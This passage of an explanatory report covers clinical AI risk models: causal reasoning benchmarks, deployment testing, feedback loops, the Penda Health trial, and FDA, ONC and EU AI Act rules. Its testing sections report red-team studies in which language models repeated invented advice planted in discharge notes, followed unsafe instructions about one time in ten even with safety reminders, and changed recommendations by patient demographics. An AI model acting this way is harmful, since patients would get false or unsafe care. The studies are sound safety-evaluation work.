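| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 64% | 95–100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7% | 29% | 56–68% |

Most of the models could state the rule about comparison groups but often failed to apply it. Similarly, a model might correctly explain that a marker need not be a cause, but still rank a marker first when a doctor asks what caused the illness.

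The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only ten causal items, although each model answered each one ten times, and because the answer key is doubtful. In the item template, the right answer is "contradiction", which means the claim must be false. But a missing comparison group leaves the claim unproven, not false, and Jullien and colleagues praise a response of "neutral" as correct. If they scored "neutral" as wrong, the models did better than the table shows.

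These models are now old. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, using non-medical questions from CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no causal puzzles. Each puzzle contains a causal diagram described in words, some probabilities, and a question, such as whether changing one thing would make another more likely. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% of 9,866 puzzles correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%.

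These scores are weaker evidence of causal reasoning than they look. A simple statistical model scored 86.8% using surface features such as the length of the question and whether the first number was larger than the second. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background and the causal diagram from the puzzles, five leading language models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even when the researchers removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers think the models probably learned CLADDER's patterns from copies in their training data, although the researchers cannot inspect that data.

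On CounterBench, a separate set of similar puzzles, every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The simple statistical model scored 79.1%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 did equally badly, whether or not GPT-5.6 used reasoning. A fair test of reasoning would normally show some difference between models so far apart, so the wording of the puzzles or the instruction to answer in one word may partly explain the low scores.

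Other 2026 results are mixed. *METER* (2026), which tests causal reasoning about a given text, reports drops of about 16% on questions about interventions and 26% on questions about what would have happened otherwise. Models do better with help. In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 used purpose-built software and a fixed analysis plan to recover the true effect of a treatment in nine of ten simulated datasets. This suggests that a language model can carry out a causal analysis once someone has decided how to do it, but it doesn't show that the model could choose the right confounders for a real hospital.

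### When is an ordinary predictor enough?

Many decisions do not require knowing causes. A hospital can estimate how many intensive care beds it will need tomorrow without knowing why patients get worse. It needs a well-calibrated predictor, which means that about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk do get worse. Van Geloven and colleagues accept ordinary predictions for planning care and for offering patients psychological support. A clinic can also use a marker to choose whom to screen, even if the marker does not cause the disease.

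A predictor used this way is still reliable only if it works for the right reasons often enough. One contributor to *Causality in digital medicine* notes that a shop can recommend ice cream to people who buy sunscreen without knowing why the two go together, but also found that neural networks for detecting skin cancer had treated bandages in the photographs as signs of malignancy. The same networks would give different results at a screening clinic where no patient was photographed wearing a bandage.

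Ranking causes also carries a risk, because the causal graph may be wrong. A pulmonary embolism can make a person faint. Suppose the builders of a disease model forgot to connect the two, and the woman with the new knee came to hospital after fainting, with no other symptoms. Her expected disablement for embolism would be zero, because the model has no path from the disease to her symptom. A ranking by probability, using the same faulty model, would still take her recent surgery into account and might keep embolism on the list.

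Estimates of treatment effects can fail in a similar way. Blood pressure tablets prevent strokes mainly by lowering blood pressure. If analysts mistook blood pressure measured after treatment for a confounder and adjusted for it, they would remove most of the benefit from their estimate and might conclude that the tablets do very little. An ordinary predictor built from the same records could still predict risk accurately for patients treated as before, as long as nobody used it to decide who should stop taking the tablets.

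These examples follow from how the calculations work and do not show how often a faulty graph would do worse in practice. *CausalGuard* (2026) addresses part of the problem with a method for estimating treatment effects when the graph is uncertain.

The case for ordinary prediction also weakens once staff act on the forecast. If a hospital uses its bed forecast to move high-risk patients to intensive care early, fewer of them may get worse, which would make the original forecast too high.

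## What should be tested before and after deployment?

Once staff act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes used to check it, so many faults are easier to find before a hospital switches the model on. Each of the five steps below is meant to detect a different fault. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but the full sequence is a proposal.

| Step | What it can catch | What it misses | Status |
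|---|---|---|---|
| Label each high-ranked feature as a finding, cause, context or care process | Orders and appointments that look like facts about the patient's body | A sensible-looking feature with a misleading effect, such as asthma in the pneumonia models | Proposal |
| Add or remove one detail and hold the rest of the case fixed | A detail with too much or too little weight | Errors that need two details together | Tested on language models |
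| Score only predictions made from data available before staff acted | A model that follows the doctors' suspicion | Earlier traces of suspicion, and illness that nobody diagnosed | Tested on sepsis models |
| Test at a new site | Dependence on one hospital's habits | Habits that hospitals share | Tested on many models |
| Compare rankings from several attribution methods | A ranking that depends on the method | A marker that every method ranks highly | Tested on a model of deaths |

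Testing a model at a new hospital has a serious gap, because it can miss errors caused by treatment habits that hospitals share. The pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals. A model trained on records from 77 of them would probably have passed a test at the last one, because doctors there probably also gave patients with asthma extra care.

### The sequence on one patient

Suppose doctors at Hospital A order a D-dimer test when they suspect a clot. The hospital builds a model with three inputs: a pulse above 100, recent surgery and a D-dimer order. The model starts from the 7% base rate and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each input. It gives the woman who had a knee replacement a 37% chance of a pulmonary embolism.

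Labelling the inputs is quick and identifies the order as the only care-process feature. The label doesn't show how much the order matters, so the hospital edits her record one entry at a time.

| Change to her record | Model's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| No recent surgery | 24% |
| Pulse below 100 | 25% |
| No D-dimer order | 3% |
| No oestrogen tablets | 37% |

Cancelling an order does nothing to a clot, yet it lowers the estimate more than removing both the operation and the fast pulse, which would lower it to 15%. A different problem, shown in the last row, is that the model has no input for oestrogen, the one cause she can still change.

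The hospital then scores the model using only information recorded before any doctor ordered the test. In the complete records, the order alone has a discrimination of 0.80, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before the doctors act, no patient has an order, so the order's discrimination falls to 0.5 and the woman's estimate is 3%. At Hospital B, which tests everyone on arrival, her estimate would be 37% again, even if no doctor there suspected a clot.

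Comparing attribution methods would not reveal the fault in this model, because sorted coefficients, permutation importance and SHAP would all rank the order first. Their agreement might reassure a developer. The comparison is more useful for an input like goserelin, the prostate cancer drug, which one method ranked 45th and another ranked 4th.

If the hospital removes the order, the model gives the woman a little under 15%. The model will look less accurate on the old records but will be more useful to a doctor who has not yet decided whether to test.

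### Editing cases for a language model

A language model accepts any sentence as input, so testers have many more details to try. They can add true details, such as the trip to Nigeria, and false ones, which should have no weight. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted a single invented recommendation into real hospital discharge notes. One note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. The nine models tested often repeated such advice. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* proposes large tests of this kind before anyone builds a model into clinical software.

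An earlier study from the same institution tested models on 300 simulated cases. Without safeguards, the models repeated or elaborated on invented diseases, test results and signs in up to 83% of cases, according to Medical Economics (2025).

An average score can hide the failures that matter most. *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 690 scenarios, using edits such as a different patient group, a missing fact or a contradiction. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 on at least one scenario. GPT-5 averaged 0.979 and never scored below 0.53.

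GPT-5 also did the first round of scoring, so it may have scored its own answers too generously. Human reviewers checked 760 responses and found that the automatic scoring gave too much credit to sympathetic answers that left out a necessary safety step. They also found that it sometimes missed cases where a model changed its recommendations based on the patient's demographic details for no clinical reason. A hospital that uses one model to grade another therefore still needs clinicians to read the high-risk answers.

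Testers can also keep the patient the same and change the stated harm of a mistake. By the threshold rule, if missing a case of diabetes is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a model should flag anyone with a risk above about 5%. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad, it should flag only people above about 95%. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the records of 768 women, asking whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. It varied the stated harms over 11 ratios and worded them in three ways.

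The models' internal activity distinguished women with and without diabetes about as well as conventional software, with a discrimination of about 0.83. But their answers shifted correctly as each kind of mistake became more serious in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. The models were small or old by current standards, but the test would suit any software meant to rank illnesses by urgency, because a model can estimate risk well and still fail to account for what the hospital has told it about how serious each kind of mistake is.

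### Reminders and repeated runs

Hospitals also need to test the instructions given to a language model. A study led by Mount Sinai, published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, examined what happens when someone instructs a model to do something unsafe. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the researchers used 20 openly available models and 601 cases, of which 501 were variants of 50 invented templates and 100 came from a database of hospital records.

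Each model chose between safe and potentially harmful actions. In some runs, it received a short reminder to verify the request or refer it to someone else if it conflicted with safety. The reminders reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, and 19 of the 20 models improved. This is a useful gain for a few added sentences, but about one choice in ten was still harmful. The cases were multiple-choice exercises about obeying unsafe instructions, so we can't tell from these figures how much harm would occur in a hospital or whether a reminder would improve a list of risk factors.

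The researchers also ran the same cases repeatedly, in groups of ten runs. In 80.4% of the groups, the model gave the same type of answer every time. In some of the others, it switched between safe and harmful answers. A single run is therefore a weak test. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in ten will pass one run 90% of the time, but it will pass ten runs in a row only about 35% of the time.

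### What should the screen say?

Suppose Hospital A has removed the D-dimer order from its model. The screen could group the woman's entries by their role instead of showing them in one ranked list.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chance of a pulmonary embolism now | 15% |
| Findings used by the model | Pulse of 112 |
| Possible causes used by the model | Knee replacement nine days ago |
| Context used by the model | 7% of patients examined here for a suspected embolism have one |
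| Possible causes not used by the model | Oestrogen tablets |

"Used by the model" is accurate for any input, whereas "risk factor" could mean a cause or only a marker. The word "possible" matters too, because she may not have a clot, and if she does, the operation may not have caused it. If the hospital had kept the order in the model, it would need a separate "care process" heading and a note that the order reflects a doctor's suspicion.

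The 15% is the probability that a clot is already there, so it requires no assumption about treatment, but a forecast does. Next week, the screen might show her risk of another clot over the coming year if she stops oestrogen and if she continues, with a note that both figures assume three months of anti-clotting drugs. Labelling the pneumonia models' output "risk of death with this hospital's usual care" would have helped doctors see that the number shouldn't be applied to a patient at home.

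The separate lists, the wording and the treatment statement are proposals, and related experiments suggest that they may not be enough. Heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models. Doctors planning sepsis treatment showed no visible reaction to a list of features that the patient shared with similar patients, so a tidier list might also be easy to ignore.

Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test by showing clinicians the same cases with one of the two wordings, chosen at random, and including some lists with a care-process feature at the top. They could count how often clinicians treated the wrong thing or dismissed a correct warning. They would also need to check the labels. An undated entry such as "immobile" could be a cause or a finding, and a screen that put it under the wrong heading could mislead clinicians more than one with no heading.

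### A randomised trial in Nairobi

After these checks, a hospital can run the model silently, with no one seeing its output. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends using this phase to check when data arrive, how well the predicted risks match outcomes, and how many alerts staff would receive. It recommends following this phase with a small pilot and a study that compares patients treated with and without the system over the same period.

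Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, took its AI Consult tool through similar stages. The tool reads what a clinician types and shows green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, but it does not rank risk factors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda introduced an early version in 2024, audited 100 randomly chosen cases, and redesigned the tool partly to avoid alert fatigue, in which clinicians start ignoring alerts because there are too many. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits, the new version was associated with 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*.

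*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial of patient outcomes at 16 Penda clinics. The trial recruited 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients without a doctor. Researchers assigned 52 of them to use AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, and 51 to use the same record system without it. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.

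The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and events such as a missed diagnosis or death. The doctors who judged each case did not know which group the patient was in.

| Outcome | Odds ratio with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
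| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The notes were clearly better with AI Consult, but the trial found no clear benefit to patients. In the raw figures, treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). Unlike these raw figures, the odds ratio adjusts for differences between officers and clinics. The two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like the first, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

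The trial could rule out a large effect but not a small one. It was designed to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. The results were consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest change in admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Better notes may also overstate the improvement in care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into them. Good advice often failed to produce the care that experts wanted. Expert doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in 28.4% of cases.

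Some patients may still have benefited. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect. A specialist later confirmed the defect. Such cases may be too rare to affect the failure rate among 9,000 patients. The trial used a model that is now old, in clinics that already audited their care, so results might differ with a newer model or in weaker clinics.

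### How a harmful model can look more accurate

Few hospitals can run a trial of this size for every model, so many monitor accuracy instead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how accuracy monitoring can fail. In its example, a cancer centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease and wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival and keeps the treatment for those with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps more.

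With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the results could be as follows.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| Model's discrimination | 0.60 | 0.71 |

For a model that gives only two different scores, discrimination is the average of two shares:

```
(survivors with slow tumours / all survivors
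 + deaths with fast tumours / all deaths) / 2

before: (60/100 + 60/100) / 2 = 0.60
after:  (60/80  + 80/120) / 2 = 0.71
```

Twenty more patients die, but the model appears to perform better because it had predicted poor outcomes for them, and those predictions helped cause the deaths.

Checking calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, would give a warning here, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But a developer might then retrain the model to predict 20%, which would make the treatment look even more pointless for them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a cycle with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood. A hypothetical model gives a transplant patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO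 only above 10%, so similar patients go without it and die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

Good calibration does not prove that a model is useful either. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, a model's predictions can match outcomes both before and after deployment only if patients' treatment stayed the same, or changed only for those whom the treatment neither helped nor harmed. Their proof assumes one yes-or-no feature, a fixed cut-off, and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but a decision that changes outcomes will still change how well the old predictions fit.

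### Measuring accuracy after staff respond

A helpful model can look worse after deployment because staff act on its warnings. Suppose software warns staff about 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat these patients and prevent 20 of the 30 from deteriorating. Only 10 patients then deteriorate, so 10% of the warnings seem correct, although 30% were. A hospital that relied on the 10% figure might switch off a model that was helping patients.

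Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this problem. When a model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct warnings was about 65% too low. They propose adding back the events that staff prevented:

```
true share of correct warnings
  = observed share + prevented events per patient / share of patients with a warning
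  = 10% + 0.02 / 0.10
  = 30%
```

For this calculation, the hospital has to know that staff prevented 20 events. That requires estimating the treatment's effect, under the usual assumption that no confounder has been left out. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its warnings, and it allows only one prediction per patient.

Another option is to hide the output for randomly chosen patients. This gives a clean comparison, but Ansari and colleagues note that it becomes harder to justify once staff depend on the model. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a more limited test of whether predictions are changing outcomes. It gives a yes-or-no answer, and a hospital can repeat it over time.

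van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to the model and then compares their patients' outcomes. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* explains that a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the model's effect from other changes over the same period. It cites a trial of CONCERN, a warning system named for the concerns that nurses enter in patients' records. Early results suggest that the system reduced deaths by 35.6%. A nurse's entry reflects the care process, so a model can apparently use such information and still help patients. The same article cautions that inputs such as vital-sign checks may create feedback loops, and a trial would not remove that risk once the system was in routine use.

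### Reporting errors

Staff also need somewhere to report errors they notice. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, extended its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A shared network could reveal that several hospitals have had the same problem with one product, even if each has seen it only once.

A useful report of a misleading list of factors would include the model version, the data the model had, the exact words on the screen and what the clinician did next, with the time of each event. Without the times, an investigator could not tell whether a D-dimer order came before or after the warning. The exact words matter because a language model can give a different answer to the same question, so the investigator might not be able to reproduce the problem.

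Reports are a poor measure of how often errors occur. People report what looks wrong, such as a colonoscopy on a list of stroke risk factors. If a model rated a man with asthma and pneumonia as low risk and he died at home, his doctor might blame the pneumonia and never suspect the software. Nobody counts unnoticed errors, so a fall in reports could mean that the software is safer or that tired staff are reporting less.

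Hospitals can partly fill this gap with figures they collect routinely. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking safety events, how many alerts staff receive and how often staff override them. Random audits like Penda's can also find errors that nobody reported, but they need to be large. If one case in 100 contains a dangerous error, an audit of 100 cases has about a 37% chance of finding none.

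## What do regulators require a system to disclose about its reasons?

Hospitals can mostly choose whether to run such tests, but some laws require or encourage developers to disclose how their software works. None of the American or European rules discussed here requires a listed factor to be a cause of the illness. If a model relies on whether a D-dimer test was ordered, a developer can generally comply just by listing the order.

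### How decision support avoids device regulation in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support. The exemption has four criteria, which the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January. The software must meet all of them:

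1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports the judgement of a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

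For the independent review, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs and explain their relevance, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The screen should also show relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data. The guidance is not binding, so a developer can use another approach that complies with the law.

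One example in the guidance is closely related to the problem of ranked factors. The software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, reads a patient's record and her latest mammogram report, then suggests follow-up options. The FDA would regulate it as a device because the developer did not adequately disclose the inputs, gave too little detail about the data, and provided no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

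A list of predictors could fill that last gap even if none of them causes the illness, because the variables only have to influence the recommendation. An accurate list for Hospital A's embolism model would put the D-dimer order first, although ordering the test does not cause an embolism.

The wording is stricter about faithfulness. If a language model gives a sensible list of factors that had no effect on its answer, the list does not identify the variables that influenced the recommendation. But the FDA does not specify how to check whether the listed variables had an influence, or how to rank them. When ranking methods disagree, as they did about goserelin, a developer could apparently use any of them.

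Two other passages might exclude some misleading factors. Under these passages, accepted sources, such as published research or clinical guidelines, should support an input's relevance to patient care, and clinicians should be able to understand what the input means. A factor listed as "white cell count" would arguably fail the second condition if the model mainly used the hour of the test. Asthma would meet both conditions, even in a model that treats it as protective against death from pneumonia, because doctors know what asthma is and why it matters.

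The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to list factors, since this can help them avoid device regulation. It also relies on clinicians to use their own judgement when they have the information and enough time, but clinicians shown heatmaps from biased models mostly failed to correct for the bias. Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, had already asked whether such software could provide explanations a doctor would understand.

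### Risk scores and urgent decisions

The FDA normally expects exempt software to offer options, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single risk score if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Paired examples in the guidance show that a small change in purpose or data can remove this leniency.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
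|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |
| Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
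| Possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results | Definitive diagnosis from images or heart tracings |

The FDA considers urgency because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software. It reasons that this bias is stronger when people have no time to consider other information, so a clinician making an urgent decision cannot properly review the basis for the software's recommendation. Software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device, however good its explanations are. Epic's sepsis model seems to fit that description. An embolism estimate for the woman with the new knee probably would too, because a large clot can kill within hours.

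Device status brings the software under FDA oversight, but it does not mean the listed factors have to be causes. The guidance does not cover the requirements that apply once software is a device.

The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the FDA's 2026 changes incremental and notes that the agency still relies on the same statutory framework. In the version issued on 6 January, the FDA moved most of its language about urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. A National Law Review article suggested that one remaining reference under the third might be an oversight. The FDA deleted that reference on 29 January, but several of its examples still cite both criteria for urgent software.

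### Model cards for hospital software

A second set of American rules covers electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", together often called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how well it performs.

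Developers also had to publish a summary of how they managed risks such as poor validity and reliability, and review it every year, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) describes. The rules covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations. But developers are responsible for deciding whether their own products fit this definition, according to ONC's *Decision support interventions*.

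A model card describes the whole tool, not the reasons for one patient's score, so a developer could comply without ranking any factors. The card could still reveal some of the errors that a ranked list does not show. A card for the pneumonia models would have disclosed that they were trained only on patients in hospital. That would have given a hospital reason to hesitate before using them to send people home, even if no one had noticed the asthma rule.

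In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping this requirement in a rule known as HTI-5. According to ONC's web page on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the rule would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, revise seven, and "fully remove" the model cards. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

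The final rule, issued on 26 October 2026, was significantly scaled back, according to Landi (2026) in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it removes 14 criteria instead of 34. But it still eliminates the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule itself, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, though some parts take effect on 1 January 2027.

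The argument about clinical utility is stronger for doctors than for hospitals. A doctor treating a breathless patient is unlikely to open a page of 31 attributes, but a committee deciding whether to buy the software could use them. Hospitals can still ask for this information in a contract. The FDA also continues to recommend disclosing much of it for software that claims the exemption, but sepsis alerts and other urgent tools don't qualify for that exemption.

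### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment.

Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for a hospital to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output.

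Neither article requires a ranked list or says that listed factors must be causes. A compliant system could therefore include an accurate list of predictors. But the Act's wording gives a regulator stronger grounds to object than the FDA's does, because it requires that a hospital be able to interpret the output correctly. If a developer put the D-dimer order under the heading "causes", a regulator could argue that the screen prevents correct interpretation. That argument would be harder to make about the ambiguous heading "risk factors". This is one possible reading of the articles, which no regulator is yet enforcing.

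Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used a high-risk system. The explanations must cover the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

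The right covers only systems listed in Annex III of the Act. These include software for emergency patient triage and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, but not diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The woman with the new knee could perhaps ask why triage software gave her a low priority, but not why a diagnostic model put her risk of a clot at 3%. Even for triage, the hospital would have to explain only the decision, not her illness. "The software gave you a low priority partly because nobody had ordered a D-dimer test" could be a proper answer.

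### Postponed duties and possible exemptions

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the European Union's high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices and other regulated products. The preamble attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The regulation does not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, but it does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so that right probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

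A developer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The preamble does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a hospital that refits a sepsis model to its own patients has changed the design.

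The EU may also reduce these duties for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, because other product law already gives equal or better protection. Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*, a commentary for life-science companies, calls the treatment of medical devices a "partial compromise". Machinery got a fuller exemption, because the amendment moved it to a part of the Act where most of the duties do not apply directly.

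Medical devices could follow, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2025) would simplify medical-device law and amend the same annex of the AI Act. Existing medical-device law requires evidence of safety and performance and instructions for safe use, but has no specific rule about explaining an algorithm's output.

In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published voluntary joint principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The regulators ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, but its logic only "when available". They define logic as how a system reached its result, which an accurate list of predictors could describe.

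### Who is responsible when a list misleads?

Courts have largely not addressed misleading lists of risk factors, so the answer has to come from general liability rules. In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence usually has to show that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the harm. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) concluded in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that doctors who follow the standard of care are generally protected, even if they reject software advice that turns out to be right. Doctors who depart from the standard because of bad software advice are much more exposed to liability.

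Suppose a model rates a man with pneumonia and severe asthma as low risk, so his doctor sends him home and he dies. If most competent doctors would have admitted him, the score is a poor defence. The exemption for decision support weakens that defence further, because it assumes that the doctor does not rely primarily on the software.

It would be harder to blame the list itself. The patient's family would have to show that the outcome would have been different without the misleading item, the same test that separates a cause from a marker. If the doctor looked only at the score and would have sent the man home anyway, the list did not cause his death, even if it was wrong.

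The family might also sue the developer, but American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product, which affects whether the family must prove negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts must consider how the developer presented the product, so a screen that labels a marker as a cause could help show a defect.

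The directive also makes some of this easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the claim is likely to be right but the technology is too complex for the patient to prove it. The court must presume a defect, unless the developer proves otherwise, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's transparency and oversight duties might count as such rules, but patients harmed by a medical device before August 2028 probably won't be able to rely on them.
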